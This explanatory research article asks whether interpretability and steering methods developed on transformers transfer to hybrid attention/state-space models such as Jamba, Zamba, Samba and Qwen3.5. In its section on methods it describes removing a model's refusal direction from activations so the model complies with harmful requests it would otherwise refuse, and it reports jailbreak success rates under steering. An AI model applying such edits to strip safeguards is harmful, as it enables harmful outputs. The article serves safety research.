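# What success on hybrid attention–state-space models shows about whether alignment and interpretability methods transfer

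## What is a hybrid attention–state-space model, and what does it mean for a method to transfer to one?

A hybrid language model has two kinds of layer for moving information between tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Some layers use attention, the core mechanism of the transformer architecture. The others, such as state-space layers, keep a running summary of the earlier text in a fixed-size memory. Jamba, Zamba, Samba, Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 are hybrids.

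Researchers have mostly used transformers to develop tools for inspecting and steering language models. Some of these tools read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Others change the activations to change the model's behaviour. When such a tool also works on a hybrid, it may do so because the hybrid still contains attention layers, as transformers do. Its success would then be little evidence that it works on state-space layers. The strength of the evidence depends on how each kind of layer works and how designers combine them.

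### Attention keeps every token

In an attention layer, the model computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The output at position $t$ is a weighted average of the values at all positions up to $t$:

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} w_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad w_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{\ell \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_\ell/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key vector. The layer multiplies the current query with every stored key, and the exponential and the division (together called softmax) turn the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. Because the exponential magnifies differences between scores, if one key matches the query much better than the rest, its token gets nearly all the weight, and the output is nearly a copy of that token's value.

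Attention requires the model to store the key and value of every past token in the KV cache, which grows with each new token. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Sliding-window attention limits both the cache size and the number of comparisons by restricting the sum to the most recent tokens, for example the last few thousand. It still compares the current token directly with stored earlier ones, so it counts as attention.

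### State-space layers keep a summary

A state-space layer replaces the comparison with a recurrence:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

The layer then computes its output from the updated state and the current input:

$$y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$$

The input at position $t$ is $x_t$, and $h_t$ is the recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that the layer updates at each token. $A_t$ controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, $B_t$ controls how the new token is added to the state, and $C_t$ controls how the layer reads the state out. $D$ passes the input directly to the output. After the update, the layer discards $x_t$ and keeps only $h_t$.

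Most of the state-space layers in current hybrids are versions of Mamba, a 2023 design in which $B_t$, $C_t$ and a step size $\Delta_t$ depend on the current token. *Samba* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full update, which multiplies the old state by $\exp(-\Delta_t \exp(A))$ and the new input by $\Delta_t$. When the step size is near zero, the old state passes through almost unchanged and the token adds almost nothing to it. A large step size clears the old state and writes the new token strongly, so the layer can skip filler words and keep a name.

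Unrolling the recurrence from an empty state shows what the summary contains:

$$h_t = \sum_{j \le t} (A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1})\, B_j x_j$$

Every earlier token remains in the state, but only as one term in a sum of fixed size. If the state is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, a token's contribution shrinks to about half a percent of its original strength after fifty more tokens. With a factor of 0.99, about 60 percent remains. The layer cannot return to a token whose term has faded or been obscured by later tokens.

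*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026) compares transformer and Mamba models of one billion parameters on texts of about 8,000 tokens. Mamba's cache takes 13.4 MiB of memory, compared with 256 MiB for the transformer's. The transformer also uses about 18 percent more computation per text, and this gap widens as texts get longer.

### Linear attention and Gated DeltaNet

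Many recent hybrids use linear attention in place of a state-space layer. The name is misleading. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, derive it from ordinary attention by replacing the exponential with a product of two separate functions, one of the query and one of the key. The sum over past tokens then no longer involves the query, so the layer can maintain it as a single matrix $W$. Leaving those two functions out of the notation, the layer computes

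$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = W_t q_t$$

Linear attention also uses a recurrent state of fixed size and makes no comparisons with individual stored tokens, so it belongs with the state-space layers. The term "non-attention layer" covers state-space, linear-attention and gated recurrent layers.

Plain linear attention only ever adds to its matrix. As associations between keys and values pile up, they interfere, and a query for one value also picks up fragments of others. DeltaNet, a refinement, first reads what the matrix already returns for the current key and then writes only the difference between that and the new value. Gated DeltaNet adds a decay factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, beside a write strength $\beta_t$:

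$$W_t = \alpha_t W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t W_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

Rearranging gives $W_t = \alpha_t W_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$, which, like the state-space recurrence, multiplies the old state by a transition and adds a new write. If $\beta_t$ is 1 and the key has length 1, reading the updated matrix with $k_t$ returns exactly $v_t$, so the new value has replaced the old one for that key. Moonshot AI's Kimi Delta Attention extends this by letting different parts of the matrix decay at different rates.

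### The residual stream and the parts of a layer

A running vector accompanies every token position through the model from the first layer to the last. Researchers call it the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that word fragment, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. A typical layer has two parts. The token mixer moves information between positions, and it can be attention or a recurrence. The feed-forward part, often called the MLP, transforms each position on its own. One layer, drawn in words, looks like this:

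residual stream → rescale → token mixer → add to the stream → rescale → feed-forward part → add to the stream → next layer

A component's write site is its output just before that output is added to the stream. The difference between the stream and a write site matters for attribution. At layer 20, the stream is a single vector that combines the embedding with everything the first 20 layers have written. A mixer's write site holds only that mixer's contribution, although the mixer computed it from a stream that already included the contributions of all earlier layers.

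Each layer in Jamba contains either an attention or a Mamba module, which mixes information across tokens, followed by a separate feed-forward part, which processes each token individually. A researcher can therefore switch off the mixer and leave the feed-forward part running. Other models separate the two jobs less clearly. *Zamba* (Glorioso, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) explains that a Mamba block as originally designed does both. The block splits its input into two paths. One path goes through a short convolution, which blends a few neighbouring tokens, and then through the recurrence. The other serves as a gate that multiplies the result. The gate and the linear maps around it can process each token much as a feed-forward part does, so switching off a whole Mamba block in Zamba removes some token-by-token processing along with the memory.

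Some new models also alter the residual stream. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a hybrid from July 2026, uses "attention residuals", in which a layer's input draws on the outputs of earlier layers with learned weights. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, puts the overhead at about 4 percent in training and 2 percent in use, for a small but consistent gain in quality. This weighting combines outputs across layers and moves no information between tokens, so it does not turn a non-attention layer into an attention layer. However, the stream in such a model is only approximately a plain running sum.

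### How designers combine the layers

The most common layout interleaves whole layers. Jamba has 32 layers in four blocks of eight, each with one attention layer and seven Mamba layers. In *Jamba*, Lieber, Lenz and colleagues (2024) chose this ratio because it needed the least computation among the variants that performed best in their preliminary tests. The model has only four attention layers, few enough to switch off one by one. With so few, it needs 4 GB of cache for a text of 256,000 tokens, compared with 32 GB for Mixtral, a transformer with a similar number of active parameters.

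Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has a higher share of attention. According to Sci-Tech Today's *Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Drops a 397-Billion-Parameter Bomb on the Open-Weight AI Race*, its largest version repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer 15 times, for a total of 45 non-attention layers and 15 attention layers. IBM's Granite 4.0 consists mainly of Mamba-2 layers with an occasional attention layer in between. IBM puts the state-space share at more than two-thirds.

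In an interleaved model, attention and Mamba layers write to the residual stream at separate points, and a researcher can switch off either kind. But an attention layer can copy a name from the start of a document into the stream, and the next Mamba layer can then store that name in its state, so finding the name in the state does not show that the state carried it across the document.

Zamba reuses a single attention block at several depths. Its backbone is a stack of Mamba blocks, and after every six of them the model calls the same block, consisting of attention and a feed-forward part, with the same weights each time. The block receives the current residual stream joined to the original token embedding, and a separate linear map for each call translates its output. That output has an unusual destination. In the equations that Glorioso and colleagues give, with $y_l$ for the translated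 output of the shared block, the following Mamba layer computes

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{Mamba}(\mathrm{Norm}(x_l + y_l))$$

The attention output thus enters the next Mamba block and reaches the stream only through that block. Switching off the block would also remove the attention call's contribution, so an experimenter who attributed all the damage to the loss of the state-space layer would be wrong.

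Zamba2 keeps the shared design but adjusts the shared weights slightly differently at each call. The 1.2-billion-parameter version has 37 Mamba-2 layers and six attention layers, according to *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025). *Mamba-Shedder* (2025) describes a variant with two shared attention blocks that alternate through the depth of the network. Sharing complicates weight edits because a change to a shared block's weights acts at every depth where the model calls that block, whereas a change to the activations can target one call.

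Samba combines Mamba layers with sliding-window attention over 2,048 tokens and gives each kind of layer its own feed-forward part. An attention layer can directly read only the tokens in its window. Information from further back must travel through a recurrent state, or be copied forward by one attention layer and read from there by a later one. Placing the relevant text beyond the window therefore limits the role of attention in a test without changing the model, but does not rule it out.

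A last group of hybrids runs both mechanisms side by side inside the same layer. Bae and colleagues count Falcon-H1 and Hymba among these. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* describes the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Hymba, in which each of the 32 layers sends its input through sliding-window attention and Mamba at the same time, averages the two results, and applies a final linear map. The two contributions have merged by the time they reach the residual stream, so an experimenter who wants to separate them has to intervene inside the layer, before the average. Removing a whole layer removes both mechanisms, so it can't show which one produced an effect.

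### Hybrids among the open models of late 2026

Hybrids were a minority among open models in late 2026, but they included some of the strongest. *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, covers the 101 entries in his gallery of model architectures. Fifteen combine attention with linear-attention layers such as Gated DeltaNet, and seven more have Mamba or similar recurrent layers. One of those seven, xLSTM 7B, has no attention, so 21 entries are hybrids, about a fifth of the total. Raschka counts each size of a model family as a separate entry, and his count does not measure how much the models are used.

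The 21 include several Qwen models from 3.5 to 3.8, Kimi K3, Ling 3.0 Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family, whose largest member has 550 billion parameters. They do not include DeepSeek V4, Gemma 4 or MiniMax M3. The gallery also lists Granite 4.1 30B as an ordinary attention model, so a hybrid's successor is not always a hybrid.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* shows three Kimi Delta Attention layers for each attention layer. The company released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). K3.1 Pro builds on K3 and replaces some of its full-attention layers with sparse attention, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. When its weights were released, it ranked first among open-weight models and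 thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions with AI agents.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, switched from linear attention back to regular attention with its M2 model. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* relays the team's explanation that linear attention worked well on ordinary prompts but lost accuracy in reasoning and multi-turn conversations. The Qwen team, however, kept its design. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 has the same three-to-one pattern over 64 layers, according to the French article *Alibaba publie Qwen3.6-27B qui bat Claude 4.5 Opus sur Terminal-Bench*.

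Small hybrids with a complete public record are often more practical than the largest models for research on how hybrids work internally. On November 30, 2026, the research institute Ai2 released Olmicro, a suite of five hybrids from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Each has 80 percent Gated DeltaNet layers and 20 percent full-attention layers. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints and a single training recipe for all five sizes, so a researcher can follow how the layers take on different roles during training. These are base models, without the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse requests, so they are better suited to studying memory than refusal.

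### The methods whose transfer is at issue

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. A researcher records the activation vector $x$ for many labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$ gives the probability of the label, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain the property in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it.

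A steering vector is a direction $v$ that a researcher adds to a model's activations while it generates text, replacing each activation $x$ with $x + cv$. The number $c$ sets the strength, and a negative value reverses the direction. Researchers often compute $v$ by subtracting the mean activation on one set of prompts from the mean on a contrasting set.

The refusal direction is the most important example for safety. It is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones. The size of an activation's component along this direction can be used to detect harmful requests. Adding the direction to activations can make a model refuse harmless requests. Removing it, by replacing an activation $x$ with $x - (\hat r \cdot x)\hat r$, where $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1, can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

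Ablation switches off a component of a trained model, or replaces its output with a neutral value such as its average, to see what changes. It needs a matched random control, which applies the same intervention to randomly chosen layers or directions of equal number or size. Removing any four layers of a 32-layer model does some harm, so only harm beyond that seen in the control is evidence that the chosen layers have a special role.

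A transplant, also called activation patching, copies a component's output from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. Suppose the two prompts differ only in a person's name. If the model's answer switches to the other name after the copy, the component carried enough information to change the answer. In a non-attention layer, a researcher can also transplant the recurrent state, which holds everything the layer has retained of the text so far. The nearest equivalent in an attention layer is its full cache of keys and values.

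A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions. It approximates each activation $x$ as $b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where only a few of the weights $f_i$ are nonzero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each direction $d_i$ and try to identify what it represents, such as a language, a topic or a tone.

Researchers commonly apply probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders to the residual stream. Hybrids also have a residual stream, so the same code often runs on them with few changes. But their state-space layers also have a recurrent state, which transformers lack. In Samba, the state of one Mamba layer holds 32 times as many numbers as the residual stream at one position, based on the dimensions Ren and colleagues give. A probe on the residual stream has access only to what the layer has read out of that state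 for the current token.

### What a claim of transfer asserts

Technique transfer means that a method developed on one architecture works on another. A full claim of transfer includes the method, where it acts, the hybrid, the effect and the control. An example would be that removing the refusal direction from the residual stream of Zamba2 lowers its refusal rate by about as much as the same procedure does in a transformer of similar size, and by much more than removing a random direction does. Such a claim is about a procedure's effect on the whole model. It leaves open which layers produced the effect, and the same success can mean different things depending on which layers did.

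For example, after 40 of Qwen3.5's 60 layers, the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of ten attention mixers, 30 Gated DeltaNet mixers and 40 feed-forward parts. A probe that works at this point reads that sum, so the property it detects could come from the ten attention layers alone, from the other layers, or from both.

The layers a model needs for a task may differ from the layers a method works through, so the two need to be identified separately. For example, a model might need its early attention layers to recognise a harmful request whose parts are scattered over a long prompt. A steering vector added near the end of the network acts only through the layers that remain, so it could suppress the refusal without involving those early layers.

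## Why can a success on a hybrid mean several different things?

Suppose a hybrid refuses 90 percent of a set of harmful requests. A researcher removes the refusal direction from its residual stream and the rate falls to 30 percent, while removing a random direction changes almost nothing. The method has transferred, with an effect of 60 percentage points. Five accounts of what happened inside the model fit this result:

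- The method works through attention only. The edit changes what later attention layers look up and copy, and the non-attention layers add nothing to the effect.
- It works through the non-attention layers only. The edit changes what they store in their recurrent states or read out of them, and attention adds nothing.
- It works through either. Each kind of layer can carry the whole effect alone, so the model could lose one kind without weakening the method.
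- It works only through both together. For example, a non-attention layer picks up the change and writes it to the stream, and a later attention layer responds to what it wrote. Without either layer, the effect disappears.
- It works through neither token mixer. The edit acts through the residual stream, which all these models have, and the feed-forward parts, which most of them have.

Steering experiments on ordinary transformers make the last account plausible. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found that steering at the feed-forward output strengthened refusal about as well as steering at the attention output in Llama-3.1-8B, and much better in Mistral-7B. Steering therefore doesn't have to act at a token mixer. The mixers may still have helped produce the signal, though, because feed-forward layers read a stream that attention layers have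 already written to.

### Two switches, four settings

To separate the accounts, a researcher can switch each kind of layer on and off and measure the effect in all four combinations. Let A stand for the attention layers and N for the non-attention layers:

| | Non-attention on | Non-attention off |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on | $v(AN)$ | $v(A)$ |
| Attention off | $v(N)$ | $v(\varnothing)$ |

An ordinary transfer test measures only $v(AN)$. Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) measured all four cells for benchmark accuracy in transformers converted to hybrids, and found that nearly all the accuracy came from sliding-window attention (*Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*).

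The table contains two different tests of each component. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. For attention, the two tests are

$$n_A = v(AN) - v(N), \qquad s_A = v(A) - v(\varnothing)$$

The first is the loss from switching attention off while the other layers run. The second is the gain from switching it on while they don't. The difference between the two is the interaction:

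$$I = n_A - s_A = v(AN) - v(A) - v(N) + v(\varnothing)$$

Starting from the non-attention layers gives the same number. A negative interaction means the two kinds of layer overlap, which *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) calls a redundant effect. A positive interaction means each kind contributes more when the other is present.

Researchers often want a single number for each component, and the Shapley value is a common choice. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s to divide a payoff among cooperating players. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies it to trained networks, with the network's units as the players and its performance with each subset of units as the payoff. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe it as a player's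 average contribution over all the orders in which players can join. Two players can join in only two orders, so the credit is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(n_A + s_A)$$

and likewise for N. The two credits add up to $v(AN) - v(\varnothing)$, the part of the effect that depends on the token mixers at all.

### What each account predicts

The numbers below are invented. They assume ideal switches, which stop one kind of layer from carrying the method's effect and do no other damage. The last row is a mixed case, in which each kind of layer supplies half the effect.

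| The method works through | Both on | Only attention on | Only non-attention on | Neither on | Attention's credit | Non-attention's credit | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-attention only | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Either | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 | −60 |
| Both together | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | +60 |
| Neither mixer | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
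| Half each | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Credits of 30 and 30 fit three rows with conflicting practical meanings. The credit averages the necessity test and the sufficiency test, so it doesn't show which one attention passed. The two tests give 60 and 0 when both kinds are needed, 0 and 60 when either is enough, and 30 and 30 when each supplies half. Kumar and colleagues point out more generally that if value appears only when every player is present, the Shapley value splits it evenly. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) also notes that different functions can have the same Shapley values.

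Reporting the interaction alongside the credits solves this problem. Since $s_A = \phi_A - I/2$ and $n_A = \phi_A + I/2$, a reader can calculate all four cells from the two credits, the interaction and $v(\varnothing)$.

The credits also depend on how the researcher divides up the model, even when the model itself doesn't change. Suppose the method needs attention and at least one of two groups that make up the non-attention layers. If the researcher counts all the non-attention layers as one player, attention gets 30. Counting the two groups separately raises attention's credit to 40 and gives each group 10, because attention now joins after at least one group in two-thirds of the possible orders. Kumar and colleagues derive the same shift for a model with a duplicated input.

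### Why one switch is not enough

Many experiments switch off one kind of layer at a time, but never both. The "either" and "neither mixer" cases in the table then look identical, with 60 in every measured cell. A researcher might conclude that the token mixers are irrelevant when each can compensate for the loss of the other.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses the same problem for neurons and attention heads. If two stones hit a bottle at once, removing either one still leaves the bottle broken, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds none. Saturation can have a similar effect even when both components contribute. If each kind of layer alone could lower refusal by 45 points, but refusal can fall by only 60 points in total, the table shows an interaction of −30.

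Copying activations between runs is another way to do the two tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions of copying. Copying activations from a normal run into a run on an altered prompt tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour. Copying from the altered run into the normal one tests whether the activations being replaced are necessary for it. If the behaviour needs two components together, restoring only one does nothing, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings the behaviour back, and corrupting only one does nothing. Neither result implies the other, so an experiment that copies in only one direction can miss a component.

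All three equal-credit patterns occur in a real transformer, GPT-2 small. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the connections among its components into AND gates, where the receiving component needs every input, OR gates, where one input is enough, and ADDER gates, where each input adds a share. They then removed one or two inputs to the same component and measured how much the model's output changed. Removing one input changed the output about as much as removing two for AND gates, very little for OR gates, and much less than removing two for ADDER gates. OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while AND gates typically joined components with different functions.

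ADDER gates also contributed most to the output, which fits Mueller's expectation that causes inside networks usually add up rather than duplicate each other. But both works concern small parts of a network. Each hybrid would still need its own test of whether its attention layers as a whole add to, duplicate or depend on its non-attention layers.

Even a complete table can mislead, because components can change their behaviour when others are disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads, which do little until a researcher disables the heads that normally do the job. In one study, the backup restored about 70 percent of the lost contribution. Suppose the non-attention layers of a hybrid backed up attention in the same way. The model might score 60 intact, 60 with only attention, 42 with only the other layers and 0 with neither. Attention would get a credit of 39 and the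 other layers 21, even though attention produced the whole score in the intact model. A positive credit may therefore reflect what a component can do when another is disabled rather than what it normally does.

### Attributing a capability and attributing a method's effect

The four cells can hold two kinds of measurement. If each holds the model's score on a task, the table attributes a capability. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, attribute a capability when they switch off attention in hybrids and test whether the models can still find a sentence hidden in a long text. If each cell holds the difference a method makes, the table attributes the method's effect. Every cell then needs two runs, one without the method and one with it:

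$$v(S) = r_{\text{without}}(S) - r_{\text{with}}(S)$$

$S$ is the set of layers left on and $r$ is the refusal rate. Fully attributing the method's effect thus takes eight measurements, plus controls.

A table of capabilities can't replace a table of results for each method. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared where a transformer stores facts with where editing can change them. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. To locate each fact, they added noise to its subject, restored the original outputs of a few neighbouring feed-forward layers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They then overwrote the fact by editing the weights of a single layer. Editing worked well in layers where many of the facts did not appear to be stored. At layer 6, the editing method's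 default, the correlation between the location result and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the location result raised this only to 94.8 percent.

A method can even change a model's output through a route that the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recounts an example from Makelov and colleagues, who transplanted activations along a direction with two parts. One part tracked a concept but had no influence on the output, while the other was normally dormant but could influence it. The transplant changed the answer by passing the signal from the first part to the dormant one. In a hybrid, a steering vector could similarly affect the output through attention even if refusal normally depended on the recurrent states.

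A probe does not change the model, so it cannot show which layers produce refusal. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that steering does not settle this either. If steering at a layer changes refusal, the researcher has found what they call a control handle, which may or may not be part of the model's own mechanism. They judged that about half of 186 claims sampled from 50 interpretability papers could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

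### When switching off attention breaks the model

The ideal switches in the invented table rarely exist. Suppose that without attention the hybrid produces only disconnected words. It then refuses nothing with or without the steering vector, so the measured effect is 0 − 0 = 0. The effect would be zero even if the vector worked entirely through the non-attention layers, because the broken model has no refusals left to remove. The result therefore doesn't show that the vector works through attention.

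This is a realistic risk. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports that removing either kind of layer from two small hybrids lowered their scores on a general-knowledge test to about chance. A steering experiment on models this badly damaged would probably give zeros whenever either kind was off, matching the "both together" row whatever the vector's real route. In the paper's Qwen3.5 model, switching off a layer also removed its feed-forward part, so a method that worked through the feed-forward parts could produce the same false pattern.

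Milder damage also matters because, as Michalak and Abreu point out, any change to one layer alters the stream that every later layer reads. Before interpreting a lost effect, a researcher needs to check that the altered model still writes coherent text, refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Bosco and Srinivasan screened their steered outputs for coherence. In one series on Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention, stronger steering cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 100 to 17.5 percent. At double that strength, the measured rate was back at 100 percent, but only 17 percent of the outputs were still coherent. Without the screen, the steering would have appeared to have no effect at that strength.

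A gentler alternative to switching layers off completely is to keep each layer's ordinary output and block only its response to the method. This also makes the "neither mixer" account testable, because a model with all its token mixers switched off can't relate one word to another and so can't recognise most harmful requests.

### Does it matter which layers are responsible?

A developer may object that the source of the success is irrelevant, because many deployed models are hybrids and a monitor or steering vector that works on them is useful in practice. Joshi and colleagues discuss a broader version of this view, pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers judge a method by its results on well-chosen test tasks rather than by whether it explains the model. They reply that success on a test supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would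 pass the test but fail at the real goal.

The objection is largely right if the developer wants to use the method on the same hybrid they tested. They need good results on the kinds of input the model will receive, and can get them without knowing which layers are responsible. The test inputs have to be representative, however. Joshi and colleagues cite probes that failed on new kinds of data and model edits that stopped working when a question was rephrased. If the hybrid uses sliding-window attention, the test inputs should include prompts longer than the window, because a method that depends on attention could fail once the relevant text lies outside it.

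The objection fails when the goal is to predict how the method will do in a different model. All five accounts predict a 60-point effect in the hybrid as tested, but they support different expectations for a model with less attention or none. If the method works through the non-attention layers, or through either kind, the success is direct evidence that non-attention layers can carry its effect. If it works through neither mixer, the success is a reason to expect the same result wherever the residual stream and feed-forward parts are similar. If it needs attention, alone or in combination, the success is no reason to expect it to work with less attention or none. Developers do change the mix between releases, as MiniMax did when it went back to regular attention.

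However, a method that needs attention in a hybrid might still work in a model without any. In a hybrid, the non-attention layers can learn to rely on attention for some functions. In a model trained without attention, those layers have to perform these functions themselves, and may develop the signals that the method uses. Switching off attention in a trained hybrid cannot show what the other layers would have learned without it.

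## Can the non-attention part of a hybrid be doing nothing?

The non-attention part does almost nothing in some hybrids made by converting a finished transformer. Because training a large model from scratch is expensive, researchers take an existing transformer, replace its attention with a mechanism that needs less compute, and train the result briefly to recover the lost quality. Benfeghoul and colleagues found that such a hybrid can score almost as well as the original while barely using its linear-attention part, a bypass that the overall score does not reveal.

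### How LoLCATs converts a transformer

Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LoLCATs*, replaced every attention layer of models such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with a layer that treats recent and older tokens differently. Ordinary softmax attention covers the 64 most recent tokens, and linear attention covers everything before them. Apart from a constant that keeps the numbers stable, the new layer computes

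$$\hat y_n = \frac{\gamma\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{window}} e^{q_n\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}\,v_i \;+\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{older}} \phi_q(q_n)\cdot\phi_k(k_j)\,v_j}{\gamma\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{window}} e^{q_n\cdot k_i/\sqrt d} \;+\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{older}} \phi_q(q_n)\cdot\phi_k(k_j)}$$

The feature maps $\phi_q$ and $\phi_k$ are small learned functions that replace the exponential, and $\gamma$ sets the relative weight of the two parts.

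Training has two steps. The first, called attention transfer, freezes the original weights and trains only the feature maps and $\gamma$. The loss is the squared difference between $\hat y_n$ and the original attention layer's output, $y_n$. The second step uses a technique called LoRA to train small corrections to the query, key, value and output weights on next-token prediction. Together the steps use about 40 million tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3 8B's original training.

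The converted Llama 3 8B averaged 70.7 on six common benchmarks, close to the original's 72.0. When Zhang and colleagues compared versions of the method, linear attention alone reached 55.3, and adding the window raised this to 70.7. But none of the versions used the window alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether linear attention helped. An ablation in *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), which converts transformers to a gated recurrent design, also has no window-only version, although two of its four versions include a window.

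### Switching off each part

Benfeghoul and colleagues made the missing comparison. They converted Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B using their own implementation of LoLCATs, and also tested a Llama 3.1 8B released by the LoLCATs team. At test time they set the output of one or both parts to zero and averaged accuracy over the six benchmarks, which are multiple-choice tests of common sense, school science and academic knowledge. The last three columns are calculated from their scores, using the Shapley value as the measure of credit.

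| | Original | Both parts | Window only | Linear only | Neither | Window's credit | Linear's credit | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68.26 | 65.48 | 65.56 | 34.78 | 34.40 | 30.93 | 0.15 | −0.46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.32 | 67.55 | 66.08 | 33.55 | 34.17 | 32.96 | 0.42 | 2.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.01 | 71.08 | 71.45 | 33.96 | 33.93 | 37.32 | −0.17 | −0.40 |

In Mistral, switching the linear part on while the window runs changes the score by 65.48 − 65.56 = −0.08 points. Switching it on without the window adds 34.78 − 34.40 = 0.38 points. The linear part's credit is the average of these changes, 0.15 points. For the window, the changes are 30.70 and 31.16, so its credit is 30.93 points, or 99.5 percent of the 31.08 points that the two parts provide together. The interaction between the parts is close to zero, so the credits can be read as each part's own contribution.

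Guessing would score about 33, because two of the benchmarks offer two answers and the others four. The models with only linear attention therefore perform at about chance. The paper also gives each score as a percentage of the original model's, which can make a weak model look better than it is. For example, Mistral without any attention still "recovers" 50 percent of the original score.

In the Llama rows, the linear part's effect varies by test, so it affects some answers even where its average contribution is near zero. In Llama 3 it raises the window's average score by 1.47 points, and about three-quarters of that gain comes from HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test on which the score rises from 65.1 to 71.6. In Llama 3.1 it raises the score on the academic test MMLU by 3.3 points and lowers the score on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, by 4.0.

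*Liger* (2025), another conversion method, shows a similar imbalance. It blends a 64-token window with gated linear attention in equal shares. Its version of Llama 3 8B scores 67.6 on the same kind of average, compared with 66.2 without the recurrent part and 54.2 without the window. These scores appear to come from separately converted models rather than one model with parts switched off. If so, the recurrent part can be trained to do a fair amount on its own, but it adds only 1.4 points when combined with a window.

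### Why the linear part learned so little

The most likely cause is that attention transfer trains the combined output of both parts to match the original layer's output, so the loss never requires the linear part to reproduce attention by itself. The window part uses the original model's queries, keys and exponential, so even before training it handles recent tokens well. Where the original layer gave most of its weight to recent tokens, the combined output is already close to the target, and the linear part's feature maps have little error to learn from. During fine-tuning, the two parts share query, key and value weights, so the model can also improve by adapting those weights to the window.

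To test this explanation, Benfeghoul and colleagues repeated attention transfer on Mistral with different targets, skipped the fine-tuning, and measured the linear part alone. Training on the combined output left it at 35.4, one point above the score with no attention at all. Training the linear part to match the original output without a window gave 47.2, and matching the original attention weights instead, as an earlier method called Hedgehog does, gave 46.9. Including the window in the target therefore explains much of the failure for Mistral. The Llama models remained weak even with the best target, at 38.2 and 35.5, so something else must also contribute to their low scores, but the paper does not identify it.

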